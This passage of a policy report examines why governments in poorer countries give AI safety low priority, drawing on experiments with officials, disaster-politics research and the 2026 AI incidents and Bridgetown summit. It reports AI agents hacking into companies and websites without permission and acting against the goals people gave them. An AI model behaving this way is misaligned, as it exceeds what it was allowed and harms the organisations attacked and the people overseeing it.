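If officials think about AI in the same way, a promise of larger harvests will affect them more than a report of failures. They may also give a speculative forecast of catastrophe as much weight as a bank's count of fraud losses, which could make them too worried or, once they notice the mistake, too dismissive. Both predictions are guesses based on an experiment about school programmes. More usefully, people paid closer attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of a statistical range.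 So if the vendor of Belmara's welfare software tested it on 200 people, a briefing on the software should say so.

### The value of a local expert

Officials also care where evidence comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC asked officials to choose between hypothetical education programmes. World Bank slides give the sample as 156 policy professionals from five workshops. Policymakers would accept an effect on enrolment 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 5.8 points smaller if the evidence was local rather than from another region.

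These are very large amounts. A February 2024 draft by Vivalt and colleagues put the figure for a local expert at 5.4 points, which they noted was more than most programmes achieve. A local expert's approval could therefore matter more than the programme's whole benefit.

Officials may strongly prefer evidence from their own country even if they treat all foreign evidence much alike. The Brazilian mayors gave studies from rich and poor countries equal weight, but this does not necessarily contradict such a preference, because Hjort and colleagues had no comparable Brazilian study to offer them.

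This preference supports Orembo's call for African institutions that produce their own evidence about safety. It also fits the experience of Papua New Guinea's surgeons, who took their own figures to the health department. A university in Lusaka could test a credit-scoring system on Zambian borrowers, but it could not produce a specifically Zambian measurement of the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI. A respected Zambian computer scientist could still tell ministers which foreign research to take seriously.

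### Teaching officials to judge evidence

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes an attempt to make officials better at using evidence. The participants were about 200 Pakistani "deputy ministers", who are career officials recruited through a highly competitive exam. A lottery gave each of them either a textbook on telling cause from correlation or a self-help book. They wrote two essays on their assigned book, then attended a workshop with a video lecture by its author.

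About six months after the lottery, the officials had to choose between deworming schoolchildren and building computer labs in a small town's schools. The researchers' instructions recommended the labs. The officials then read about a randomised trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. The share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80% among those who had studied causal reasoning, but there was no such shift in the self-help group.

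The trained officials who switched were those who had previously underestimated the benefits of deworming, which suggests they were responding to the evidence and not just trying to please the researchers. A later abstract, *Training Policymakers in Soft and Hard Skills* (Mehmood, 2022), reports that a year after the training, these officials were still twice as likely to choose policies backed by trials in their official work, and gave those policies three times the funding. But few advocates could arrange training like this, which was compulsory, counted towards the officials' graduation and offered prizes for the best essays.

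This training might also have mixed effects on AI safety. Trained officials were willing to spend 300% more public money on randomised trials, and 50% less on data that showed only a correlation. A trained official might insist that a vendor test its welfare software properly before she buys it. But she might dismiss warnings about loss of control, because nobody can run a randomised trial of it.

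### Teaching officials about AI

The same researchers also ran a trial on AI itself, reported in *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024). They randomly assigned senior Pakistani officials to workshops on AI, which changed the officials' attitudes to adopting it and their funding for digitisation. They also randomly assigned some officials to "AI fairness activism", which reduced their willingness to adopt AI and their funding for digitisation. On an online platform, citizens rated officials higher after the AI training, especially for handling land disputes, and lower after the fairness activism. The abstract reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

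*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021) appears to be an earlier plan for the same trial. It proposed dividing 300 deputy ministers equally between a workshop on AI's benefits, a workshop on its harms and no training. The workshops were scheduled over two days in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Officials who have since used chatbots and read about AI incidents might react differently.

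The trial suggests that teaching officials about AI's faults can lead them to budget less for digitisation. This doesn't mean they will spend more on safety, since an official could cancel a useful land registry without testing any of the systems her department already runs. To find out whether such teaching makes safety a priority, researchers would need to measure spending on testing, oversight and complaint handling.

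The result is also a problem for the innovation frame, because these officials behaved as if they had to choose between safety and innovation, which Wiaterek and colleagues deny. A workshop that presented testing as a way to make adoption succeed might have had a different effect. Another problem is that officials who become more cautious may become less popular, as the citizens' ratings suggest.

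Pakistan is now training many more officials. In August 2026 its IT ministry, a national technology fund and the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud launched a programme for senior officials (MEA Tech Watch, *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector*, 2026). The training covers governance, but its purpose is to speed up AI adoption. Another project aims to help train more than a million civil servants by 2028 (United Nations University, *From Pakistan to the World*, 2026). If the trial is right, the balance between governance and adoption in these courses could affect what departments buy, and Alibaba Cloud has an obvious interest in those purchases.

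Advocates may also get further with specific requests. In another Pakistani trial, *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), training junior officials in the usefulness of empathy raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, but only when blood banks asked for their exact blood type. By analogy, asking an official to add a testing clause to next month's welfare contract may work better than asking her to take AI safety seriously.

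### Why AI safety is harder to sell than a tax letter

The policies in these trials were much easier to accept than most AI safety measures:

| Case | What officials had to do | Evidence of benefit | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors | Send reminder letters | Several randomised trials | 15–24 months later |
| Vivalt and Coville's survey | Revise an estimate | Clear numbers, some of them invented | Minutes later |
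| Training in causal reasoning | Choose deworming over computer labs | A trial with a 20-year follow-up | About a year later |
| AI safety | Pay inspectors or maintain an emergency plan every year | Some for testing software, very little for frontier risk | Would need several budgets |

A reminder letter costs little, brings in money, and needs only a mayor's order. Hjort and colleagues ask whether information would be enough to get a difficult or expensive policy adopted. An AI inspectorate costs money every year, and if it works the public may never notice. Officials could be convinced of its value and still cut it when money ran short, as Malawi's health ministry cut tertiary care.

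An email experiment by Schiff and Schiff was about AI policy, but it involved state legislators in the United States. This kind of experiment can show which messages get a busy office's attention. Keeping that attention until the budget vote is much harder, particularly in countries where legislators have no staff to follow the subject.

Experiments on national governments would also need more countries than exist. Suppose a briefing raised the share of governments adopting a safety policy from 32% to 42%, the same gain that attending the Brazilian session produced. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 360 governments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, but there are only about 130 LMICs. So researchers have to study municipalities, agencies or individual officials, whose choices may not determine national priorities.

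Researchers could at least measure officials' individual priorities better. In *The Policy Preferences of Deputy Ministers*, Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 1,000 Pakistani officials to pick their top two of nine policy priorities and divide a budget between them, while varying how much of one they had to give up to fund the other. Few officials would probably put AI safety in their top two, so a version for AI would have to ask them to divide the budget between AI safety and something familiar, such as roads or clinics. If researchers repeated the exercise a year after a briefing, they could see whether officials would still give up some road funding for AI safety.

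## Which features of AI risk make it hard to act on?

A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for AI safety will want to know how much harm AI could do, how anyone has measured it, and what the money would achieve. Shiffman and Smith list these points as severity, credible indicators and effective interventions. Deployment risks have fairly credible indicators and fairly effective interventions. Frontier risks could do far more harm, but nobody can measure them well, and a government that hosts no leading AI developer may doubt that it can reduce them.

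### How much harm counts as severe?

Deployment harms mostly fall on one person or household at a time. Belmara loses US$40 million a year to voice-cloning fraud. The losses ruin some of the victims, but in an economy of, say, US$75 billion they come to about 0.05% of annual output, so a finance minister could easily rank them below malaria or bad roads.

Frontier risks involve larger and more sudden losses. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, compare several definitions of severe harm from AI and propose their own:

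| Definition | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic loss | Share of Kenya's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) and OpenAI (2025) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 150% for a loss of US$200 billion |
| New York law | 100 or more | At least US$1 billion | 0.8% |
| California law | More than 50 | More than US$1 billion | 0.8% |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of the country's GDP | 5%, or US$6.5 billion |

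The developers' threshold excludes most disasters that could ruin a poorer country. A loss of US$200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output, and Britain could borrow to recover. The same loss would be one and a half times Kenya's annual output. Ireri and colleagues want developers to set the threshold as a share of GDP instead, so that a US$10 billion disaster in Kenya would count.

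A loss of that size would already exceed the US$1 billion threshold in either American law. The proposal would help only countries with a GDP below US$20 billion, because only for them is 5% of GDP less than US$1 billion. For São Tomé and Príncipe, with a GDP of US$822 million, the threshold would be about US$41 million, which a single attack on a bank might reach.

Ireri and colleagues also require that the harm be sudden and that it would not have happened without frontier AI. The second condition is hard to prove. If AI-written messages preceded a massacre in a country with a history of ethnic violence, investigators could rarely rule out that radio broadcasts and rumours would have caused it anyway.

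Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that countries in the Global South have more to lose from advanced AI than rich ones do. They mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. Companies in rich countries could automate the call-centre and IT jobs they have moved abroad. Wars could become more destructive, and rulers could find it easier to watch and censor their opponents. People in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which could make them easier to manipulate. Models built on Western data could push local cultures aside. A sixth risk, that AI systems pursuing the wrong goals could kill very many people, applies to all countries.

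The argument for acting on AI risk is most persuasive when it concerns a local weakness, such as an economy's dependence on outsourced office work. But a minister who fears that her country will fall behind may speed up AI adoption instead of paying for safety.

The case for treating loss of control as a local risk is weaker. Ireri and colleagues conclude that misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, takes no separate form in Africa. Developers use the same training methods and model designs for systems used in Lagos and London. However, unfamiliar languages and conditions may expose a fault that tests elsewhere missed.

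### Victims, regulators and numbers

Iluobe and Selvan think African governments pay more attention to near-term risks partly because these risks have identifiable victims, create pressure at home and fit existing regulation. For example, a Belmaran who loses her savings to a cloned voice can tell a journalist. Her bank can record the loss, and the central bank already supervises her bank. Deepfakes also target politicians themselves.

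AI models have recently hacked into websites, but a Belmaran minister is unlikely to have met anyone harmed by an AI system that escaped control, and no Belmaran agency is responsible for preventing such harm. Iluobe and Selvan do not test their explanation, and it fits some frontier risks badly. For example, an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would leave millions of people without electricity, and many countries already have a cyber response team to deal with such attacks.

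Even fraud figures need care, because a bank knows how much its customers lost but may not know whether the voice on the phone was AI-generated. For frontier risk, tests of AI models are probably the best hope of getting local figures. Ireri and colleagues suggest starting with a known danger, such as a disease outbreak. Researchers would then look for the weaknesses that let it do harm, work out who is exposed, and ask whether AI could make the harm much worse. If it could, they would test AI models under local conditions.

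The Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, well below the WHO's threshold of 4.45. A doctor in a well-staffed hospital may notice when a model gives bad advice, but a nurse in a rural clinic may be working alone. A test for such a clinic would need to account for this, mix languages as patients do, and interrupt the connection.

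A health minister could learn from such a test how often the model gives dangerous advice, but not how many people would die as a result. To estimate that, Ireri and colleagues would ask AI specialists what models will be able to do, and ask local experts in health and conflict what would follow. The estimate would still depend heavily on judgement. They have not run any of the tests they propose.

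In 2025 Kenya joined seven other countries and the European Union to test AI models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The testers found that safeguards worked less well in languages other than English, as Dias recounts in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026), a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI.

Kenya had limited control over the testing exercise. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the Kenyan team labelled and analysed the Kiswahili results, and found that some models gave partial instructions for doing harm even when they added disclaimers. But the participants used Singapore's tools to apply the categories of harm, and Kenya has no documented right to test the models again. Without repeated tests, Kenyan officials cannot tell whether the problem is growing.

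### What would the money buy?

The main intervention for deployment risk is AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. Dias interviewed 20 people who do this work in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and many said that a lack of computing power was a major obstacle. Renting specialised processors from Google costs between about US$500 and US$64,000 a month. A large Stanford University evaluation of 30 models required about US$38,000 for access to the commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time for the others.

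A small test can be much cheaper. Ireri and colleagues consider a project in which a model produces 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) at US$10 per million:

50 × US$10 = US$500

The stated cost of US$6,000 a month looks like a mistake, though US$6,000 would be right for a year of monthly tests. Testing several models would cost more, but even Belmara could afford to test one or two.

Staff who can test AI systems are hard to find. A testing team needs programmers, statisticians, lawyers and people who know the setting where the system will be used, such as a clinic or welfare office. Adapting a foreign test also takes time. To make an American bias test suitable for India, researchers had to check and rewrite the questions, translate them into seven languages, have people verify the translations and devise new ways to score the answers. Officials who learn these skills may leave for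 better-paid jobs abroad.

Budgets are small too. Dias reports that India initially allocated roughly US$2 million to AI trust and safety and Brazil roughly US$7 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute received US$65 million in 2025. The comparison is rough because the budgets may cover different things. India's allocation comes to less than a fifth of a US cent per person.

Dias suggests checking the supplier's procedures when a system is too difficult to test, starting with important uses such as health care and finance. Belmara's digital ministry could ask who at the software company approves changes and what happens when a pensioner complains. These checks would catch a careless supplier but could miss software that cuts off the wrong people despite its supplier's care. Neither Dias nor Ireri and colleagues estimate how much harm testing prevents, the figure a finance ministry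 would most like to see.

### Influence without a developer

Testing is less useful against frontier risk if nobody has to act on the results. Belmara could find a dangerous fault in a foreign model and be unable to make the developer fix it. Abungu and colleagues accept much of this. People could still reach a blocked model through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and the data centres running it might be in another country. Dias adds that the EU's rules for foreign AI companies provoked tariff threats, which most developing countries could not withstand, especially those that depend on aid.

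Abungu and colleagues conclude that these countries should act now, while companies are still developing the systems. Their argument gives these governments a good reason to want influence over development, but it doesn't show that they have any. A government that cannot control how people use a model at home may have even less influence over how a company develops it abroad.

Abungu and colleagues propose the first four levers below. Open models come from Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*. All five are proposals without a record of success on frontier risk:

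| Lever | Possible first step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Appoint a study group on the most advanced AI | Good advice gives ministers no power over companies |
| Policy and law | Set out how to prevent and limit harm from advanced AI | Developers may ignore a small country's rules |
| Coalitions | Press developers and Western governments together | Members may want different things |
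| Researchers and civil society | Ask Western campaigners to put questions to developers | It works only if Western governments or companies listen |
| Open models | Test models that developers share with outsiders | Developers may not share enough to reveal serious faults |

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, combine the first and third levers. They want the Africa AI Council to convene a temporary working group on AI safety, and African governments to develop their own experts. This would at least let several countries share a few specialists. Abungu co-wrote three of the works that argue for African action on advanced AI, so the agreement among those three is not independent support for it.

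Market size may give a few countries more leverage. According to figures Dias cites, India accounts for 16% of visitors to ChatGPT and Brazil for 5.8%. OpenAI would be reluctant to lose the Indian market and might agree to extra tests in Indian languages to keep it. Belmara doesn't have a comparable market on its own.

A government's doubts about its influence abroad also apply to only some of the measures it could take. Belmara cannot stop a foreign model from finding weaknesses in its power grid, but it can repair them, keep manual controls working and practise restoring power. These measures require leaders who will keep paying to prevent a disaster that has not happened.

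### Why prevention wins few votes

Research on natural disasters suggests that voters do little to reward leaders for prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster spending with election results in the United States. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for preparing for one. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness avoids about US$15 of future damage, so a president who spends to win votes will neglect the better investment.

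Similar incentives exist in India. Cole, Healy and Werker (2012) analysed data on rainfall, relief and elections there in *Do voters demand responsive governments?* Voters punished the ruling party for bad weather, but fewer did so when its government responded vigorously. Cole and colleagues also found signs that voters considered only the year before the election, and that governments were more generous with relief in election years.

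Whether voters reward a policy also depends on the kind of benefit it provides. Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues found in *How do voters respond to welfare vis-à-vis public good programs?* that voters in rural West Bengal rewarded welfare benefits to particular households but not local public goods, although they said they had gained from both. Protecting a power grid is a public good, while compensation for fraud victims goes to people who know they received it.

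Suppose a plan to protect Belmara's grid costs US$1 million a year. The chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 2% a year, and the plan would reduce the damage by US$400 million. Its average yearly benefit is eight times its cost:

0.02 × US$400 million = US$8 million

But the chance of getting through a five-year presidential term without an attack is:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

Nine presidents in ten would therefore pay for the plan and have nothing to show for it at the next election.

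Voters may be less short-sighted than this suggests. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 American study, reports that legislators underestimate how much the public cares about preparedness. Healy and Malhotra could still be right, because people may favour preparedness when asked but forget to credit the party that paid for it.

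AI also differs from floods and storms, which recur, so economists can estimate what preparing for them saves. The 2% figure for Belmara is invented, and nobody has a reliable one to replace it. After a flood, a government can hand out food and money, but if people lost control of a very capable AI system, there might be no way to provide relief. A government could try to blame a foreign developer for an AI disaster, though voters who punish a ruling party for the weather might not accept that. Where elections are not competitive, leaders have less reason to care what voters reward.

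The comparison works best for large cyberattacks, because they do damage that a government can repair in public. It also suggests choosing precautions that are useful in ordinary years. If Belmara's grid fails every rainy season, a team that practises restoring power after a cyberattack will have plenty of work that voters notice.

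## Do AI incidents put safety on the agenda?

Leaders who get little credit for preventing a disaster may still act once one has happened, or nearly happened. In 2026 AI models hacked into computer systems without permission, and some people who build such models warned that much worse could follow. These events probably help explain why the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety that November. There is much less evidence that the events changed laws or budgets in low- and middle-income countries.

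### When a shock leads to policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected the agenda of the US Congress. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a focusing event quite narrowly. It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Officials and the public also learn of it at about the same time, so neither has extra time to decide how to describe it.

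In Birkland's cases, attention alone did not produce policy. Seismologists and engineers had ideas for reducing earthquake damage and pressed Congress to adopt them. No equally organised group pressed for measures to reduce hurricane damage, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill bills for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. In Kingdon's terms, the spill opened a policy window for people who already had a proposal.

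The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1972 why attention usually fades. Drawing on American concern about pollution, he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem, but the public does not.
2. A shock alarms the public, and people are optimistic that the government can solve the problem.
3. People realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
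4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought that the agencies and programmes created in the second stage usually survive the later stages and continue to have some effect. This suggests judging a shock by what a government set up before people lost interest. His model is hard to refute, though, because it gives no length for any stage, so almost any rise and fall in interest will fit it.

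Both men worked from American cases, where the disaster or pollution was domestic. The AI incidents of 2026 mostly happened far from poorer countries. A foreign disaster can still prompt a government to act. Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, but it had a large anti-nuclear movement and had previously passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Few LMICs have a comparable movement for AI safety.

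Governments' interest in AI safety had risen and fallen once before 2026. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023 with the Paris meeting in the same series in early 2025. The Paris organisers called theirs an "action" summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone advises advocates to draft policies while interest is low, so that the policies are ready if an incident revives it.

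Birkland's cases support this advice, but the policy also has to fit the incident. If AI agents hacked a foreign company, Belmara's half-time AI official could use the news to argue for protecting the power grid. The news would not help her much with the bill on welfare software, because that bill deals with ordinary errors.

### The events of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reported several other hacking incidents, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

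In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development.

The attack on Hugging Face meets some of Birkland's conditions, since it was sudden and unusual and suggested that greater harm was possible. But the direct harm fell on one American company, which knew about the attack before the public did. The attack was foreign news to a minister in Lusaka. If an AI agent emptied accounts at a Zambian bank, we would learn much more about whether incidents move LMIC governments.

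### What governments said and did

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, spoke about AI at the Global Fintech Fest, an industry conference, at about the time Coxon resigned. She called for guardrails and human oversight because of increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, misinformation, and the risk of AI misaligned with human goals, according to a Hindustan Times column by Nanya Sudhir, a former UN development economist.

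Sitharaman's remarks on misalignment are notable because finance ministers decide what gets paid for and are often the hardest to interest in a new kind of risk. Misalignment is also a frontier risk, a category that African leaders have seldom discussed in their speeches on AI. However, Sudhir covers the remarks in one sentence, so it is unclear how much of the speech was about misalignment or whether Sitharaman mentioned the attack on Hugging Face.

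India's main safety measures predate the incidents. Sudhir dates the establishment of India's AI Safety Institute to the end of 2025, and the government issued its data-protection rules in November 2025. Sudhir sees the AI companies' calls for a slower pace as a brief chance for regulators to catch up. He recommends that India review its AI rules every six months, but does not claim that ministers have accepted this.

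At the UN in September, leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America voiced growing concern after the breaches and researchers' warnings, according to the Reuters report in Dunya News. Their complaints were often about power. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who is accountable for harm.

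South Africa and Pakistan had made similar complaints at the UN's Geneva dialogue in early July, just before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents may have drawn more attention to these governments' complaints, but they did not cause the complaints.

Domestic decisions follow no clear pattern. On 7 October, about two weeks after the UN debates, a Kenyan Senate committee advised dropping the country's AI bill. Eswatini launched its AI safety centre on 27 October, but the centre's planned work has little to do with AI agents that hack into companies, and its founders may have begun planning before July.

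### The Bridgetown summit

The clearest response to the incidents was the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted on 23 November 2026. The public had known about it for only a few weeks; Nationnews published *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) on 31 October.

When Goldberg asked what had prompted the summit, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cited growing concern about AI models that had hacked into websites, including public ones, and acted against the goals people gave them. He added that dangers arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. The organisers therefore used concern about frontier models to call a meeting on a much wider set of problems.

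The UN expected about 150 participants at the Bridgetown summit, in person and online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Those expected included ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, AI company leaders and heads of AI safety institutes. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* cites other advance information from the UN that put the expected number at over 250.

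The UN's scientific panel on AI held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). French president Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft president Brad Smith sent video messages.

The politicians who feature most in news reports of the summit are Mottley, Macron, Noura Al Kaabi of the United Arab Emirates and Finnish minister Lulu Ranne. All four come from high-income countries, so the summit is weaker evidence about LMIC governments than its theme suggests.

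One roundtable covered testing AI models, lessons from incidents, preparedness and national capacity. The other covered access to AI and the representation of different languages and cultures. Military uses were not on the agenda, though Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Even at a safety summit, some speakers focused on spreading the use of AI. Al Kaabi presented her country's Arabic-language models and its AI lessons in schools. Smith said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but also needed to spread more quickly in the Global South, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. The Finnish transport ministry concluded from the summit that countries should develop AI in a well-governed way and share its benefits more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for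 human-centric and well-governed*.

Mottley made some of the most specific demands. She agreed that an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale.

Such a condition could help with systems that a government buys. Belmara could write one into its contract for welfare software, provided its offices could still pay pensions by hand. But it would not stop an agent running abroad, which Belmara never bought, from attacking a Belmaran bank. Mottley's demand for compensation is more relevant there, but enforcing it would require a court or an international agreement that could make a foreign company pay.

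The organisers had not planned to negotiate a text. The summit instead issued the "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres called on governments to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to agree on safety standards, on how to test AI systems and on the minimum that developers must disclose, allAfrica reports. Under his proposal, independent bodies would check the most advanced models, and countries would get help to carry this out.

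He asked governments to develop the framework within a year. Gill had said beforehand that countries could use it to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung reports that it is still unclear which governments will endorse the call, and that there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

The call contains no firm financial commitments. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries develop AI skills and infrastructure, with a target of about US$3 billion in initial pledges, but the call lists no donors. Participants also suggested that neighbouring countries share graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI systems.

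The money could fund more incident response teams. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 of them, while low-income countries have six. Even if each of the six is in a different country, most of the roughly 25 low-income countries have none.

The summit is evidence of concern, but it did not meet the other two tests of political priority because it produced no policy or funding. International surgery conferences in Kampala and Freetown also failed to change policy in their host countries.

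### Did the incidents cause the summit?

Gill helped organise the summit, so he should know why it took place, but he also had a reason to present it as a response to an urgent danger. Several other explanations also fit the same facts.

Interest in AI was already growing. On Gill's count of General Assembly speeches, mentions of AI grew by an average of about 42% a year from 2017 to 2025, when they reached about 50. Another year at that rate would have given:

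50 × 1.42 ≈ 71

That would leave most of the rise to 135 in 2026 unexplained. But Rahman counted only five mentions in 2022. If they rose from five to 50 in the next three years, they more than doubled each year, and one more year at that rate gives:

50 × 2.15 ≈ 108

On this calculation, the earlier trend accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from 50 to 135. The calculation is rough because it mixes two people's counts, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on the starting year and that the incidents may account for little of the rise.

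The UN also had its own plans. The General Assembly had created the scientific panel through resolution 79/325, which provides for the panel to brief it up to twice a year. Guterres was already asking for the global fund in February (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). New York University's Center on International Cooperation had proposed common tests for frontier models a month earlier, in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026).

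At the Geneva dialogue in July, Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities, according to the United Nations text of his speech, and called for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI, as a United Nations news report recounts. Costa Rica proposed compatible systems for reporting incidents, according to a United Nations transcript from the same month. Most of what the organisers and participants asked for in Bridgetown therefore has an earlier version:

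| Request in Bridgetown | Earlier version in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common tests and transparency for advanced models | January: NYU CIC proposes both for the UN dialogue |
| Money and computing power for poorer countries | February: Guterres asks for a US$3 billion fund to help provide both |
| Sharing information about serious incidents | July: Costa Rica proposes compatible incident reports |
| A framework with independent oversight | September: Guterres raises it at the General Assembly |

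Only the last of these earlier versions came after the attack on Hugging Face, and people had called for independent oversight of AI long before 2026. In September, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed. The incidents did not supply the ideas, which is consistent with Kingdon's theory.

The tone seems firmer than in February, but the difference could come from who had to agree rather than from anything that happened in between. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at the India AI Impact Summit that favoured voluntary, industry-led measures and wider access to AI. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for independent oversight. Dozens of governments had to accept the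 February text, whereas the Bridgetown hosts could issue their call without negotiating it.

The warnings from AI laboratories are harder to separate from the incidents. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman addressed the Security Council in person in September, and that both had called for slower development, as had Elon Musk. Guterres cited technological outages, cyberattacks and the developers' warnings together in his opening speech in Bridgetown, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

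The incidents may also have partly prompted the warnings. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced of the need for more caution "over the last few months", a period that included the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack alarmed him and he then alarmed ministers, it affected them indirectly.

The hosts also had their own motives. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and a departing leader may want a summit on a subject he cares about regardless of that year's events. Mottley has long argued that small states should help write global rules.

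The incidents are most useful for explaining why the UN added a special meeting to a full calendar and put safety in the meeting's title. They explain less of what people proposed there, and very little of why poorer countries want more influence.

Records could settle much of this. If Guterres's office first wrote to Mottley about a safety summit before 16 July, the attack on Hugging Face cannot have prompted the idea. If the first letter dates from late September and mentions the attacks, Gill's account becomes much more plausible. It would also help to know whether the scientific panel had already chosen Barbados for its November meeting, because the UN might then have added a summit since many experts would be there anyway.

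For LMIC governments, the best period to study is the roughly seven weeks between Hugging Face's disclosure and Coxon's resignation, because ministers could already react to the attack but the loudest warnings from the laboratories had not yet begun. If a central bank told commercial banks in August to prepare for attacks by AI agents and cited Hugging Face as the reason, that would be good evidence that an incident can change policy on its own. Researchers could also compare draft UN speeches from June and September to see whether the new passages were about hacking or about jobs and investment.

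### Has the attention lasted?

At the start of December, only eight days after the summit, it was too soon to tell. Other problems were already competing for attention on the day of the summit. Guterres also spoke in Barbados about the rising cost of fuel and energy, and about his disappointment that the COP31 climate conference had ended without an overall agreement, according to CBC Barbados' *Guterres commends Barbados for punching above its weight globally*. He plans to urge his successor to focus on controlling AI, but the successor may have other priorities.

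More speeches will not settle whether incidents put AI safety on the agenda, because ministers will prepare remarks on AI for scheduled meetings even if they have stopped thinking about it in between. The UN holds its second dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027, Switzerland hosts an AI summit in June, and Britain hosts the G20 summit in December.

Budgets are a better measure. India's finance minister normally presents the national budget on 1 February, less than five months after Sitharaman's call for guardrails. More money for the AI Safety Institute, or new money for defending banks against AI-assisted attacks, would suggest that her concern had lasted through the third of Downs's stages, when people find out what a solution costs. For the poorest countries, someone could count the incident response teams again at the end of 2027 to see whether there are still six.

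## How do domestic conditions and relations with larger powers matter?

If India's next budget adds no money for AI safety, its finance minister may have forgotten her concern about it, or she may have decided that the money would do more good elsewhere. Governments of poorer countries often have reasonable grounds for that decision. Some also depend on American or Chinese technology, which can make strict rules expensive.

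### Is low priority a sensible choice?

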